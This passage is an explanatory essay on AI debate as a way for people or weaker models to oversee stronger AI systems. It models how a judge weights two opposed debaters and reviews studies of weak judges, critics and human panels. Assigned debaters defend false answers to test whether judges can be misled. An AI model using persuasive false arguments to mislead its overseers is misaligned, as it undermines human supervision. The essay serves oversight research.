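Instructions that describe real hostility have worse effects. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, all-negative relations lowered the accuracy of open models. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), which compares debate methods on text and image questions, found that the adversarial method Div-MAD did clearly worse than DMAD, a less adversarial method that combines several perspectives. With Llama 3.1 8B, Div-MAD averaged 38.2%, lower than a single model's score. But the two methods differ in other ways besides their level of opposition, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only one instruction.

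These results suggest that debate works better when agents resist agreement somewhat than when they flatter each other or disagree on principle. This fits Du and colleagues' early finding that models reached better answers after longer debates when prompts encouraged them to hold on to their own solutions. It remains unclear whether hostility only delays agreement. Shen and colleagues stopped after two revisions, when two-thirds of the initial disagreements among hostile agents remained. Longer debates with the same instructions could show whether those groups eventually agree, and on which answers.

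### A judge between two fixed debaters

In judged debate, two equally capable debaters argue before a judge, who is a person or a weaker model, and the debaters do not need to agree. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honest arguments would win even if the judge could not have found the answer alone.

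As a network, this arrangement is simple. One debater stays at +1 and the other at -1, because their instructions fix their positions. A negative link between them would have no effect, since neither of them moves. The judge has a positive link to each debater and may also hold an opinion s before the debate. An averaging judge ends at

x = w₀s + w₊ − w₋

where w₀ is the weight on its own opinion, w₊ and w₋ are the weights on the two debaters, and the three add up to 1. If the judge has no opinion of its own (w₀ = 0), it lands exactly at the difference between the debaters' weights. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to a verdict of 0.2 in favour of the first debater.

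If those weights are fixed, the first debater always wins, so when a coin toss decides which debater defends the truth, the judge is right half the time, however long the debate lasts. The judge does better than chance only if the debater who defends the truth tends to receive more weight, so the weights must depend on the quality of the arguments. They can't do so under the DeGroot, opposing or repelling rules when the weights are fixed in advance.

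A judge with a strong wrong opinion changes its mind only if the debaters' weights differ even more. Suppose the claim is true, s is -0.8 and w₀ is 0.5. The debaters' weights must then differ by more than 0.4. Since they add up to 0.5, the true side needs a weight above 0.45, which leaves the false side less than 0.05.

### When a judge can check the arguments

Early experiments gave honest debaters an obvious advantage by hiding evidence from the judge. In an influential 2024 study of this kind by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that the benefit was much less consistent when judges had the same information as the debaters.

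Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested what a judge needs when nothing is hidden. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer alone, an arrangement known as consultancy. The measure was macro-F1, a score that gives equal importance to recognising correct and incorrect solutions:

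| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | -0.2 points |

The critic helped in the three pairings where it was clearly better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had given its view, which they treated as something to summarise rather than check.

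This distinction corresponds to the two kinds of weight. A judge that summarises testimony gives the critic a weight whether or not the criticism is sound, while a judge that checks a counterexample can give it full weight if it is valid and none if it is not. The main benefit was that judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so a single criticism was about as useful as a longer debate. With only five pairings, however, Elasky and colleagues cannot fully separate these two conditions from the models' general ability.

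The critic in this experiment was also free to agree, unlike a debater with an assigned side, so its position gave the judge information before the judge read any argument. Fixing the debaters at +1 and -1 removes that information, and the judge has only the arguments to use.

### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept the assigned sides. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, for three turns each. The judges chose between the two answers before and after reading the debate:

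| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who questioned a single model arguing for one answer did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

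The result for people is encouraging but less decisive than the title suggests. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the participants began with a false general belief, and the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final accuracy was 57.6% among roughly 90 people, which is still compatible with guessing. Another group that read debates before discussing them also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

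Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges true or false general beliefs in their prompts. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had received. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. It seems to have given more weight to the debater who agreed with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, though about four in five of its verdicts were still wrong.

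Using several judges helped people more than it helped models. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts by vote, human groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Discussion among the judges afterwards did not improve accuracy further, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Letting an AI judge overrule a majority vote may reduce accuracy. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* cites an experiment in which a model read the full record of a peer debate and decided whether to overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, and overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

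Discussions among AI judges are a form of peer debate, and they show what determines the weights. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. This happened even though the copies with correct answers tended to be more confident. In panels of different models with different assigned personas, the pattern reversed, with judges in a correct minority giving up their answer 11.1% of the time and judges in a wrong minority adopting the right one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but slightly lowered that of the identical panels, from 50.9% to 48.1%.
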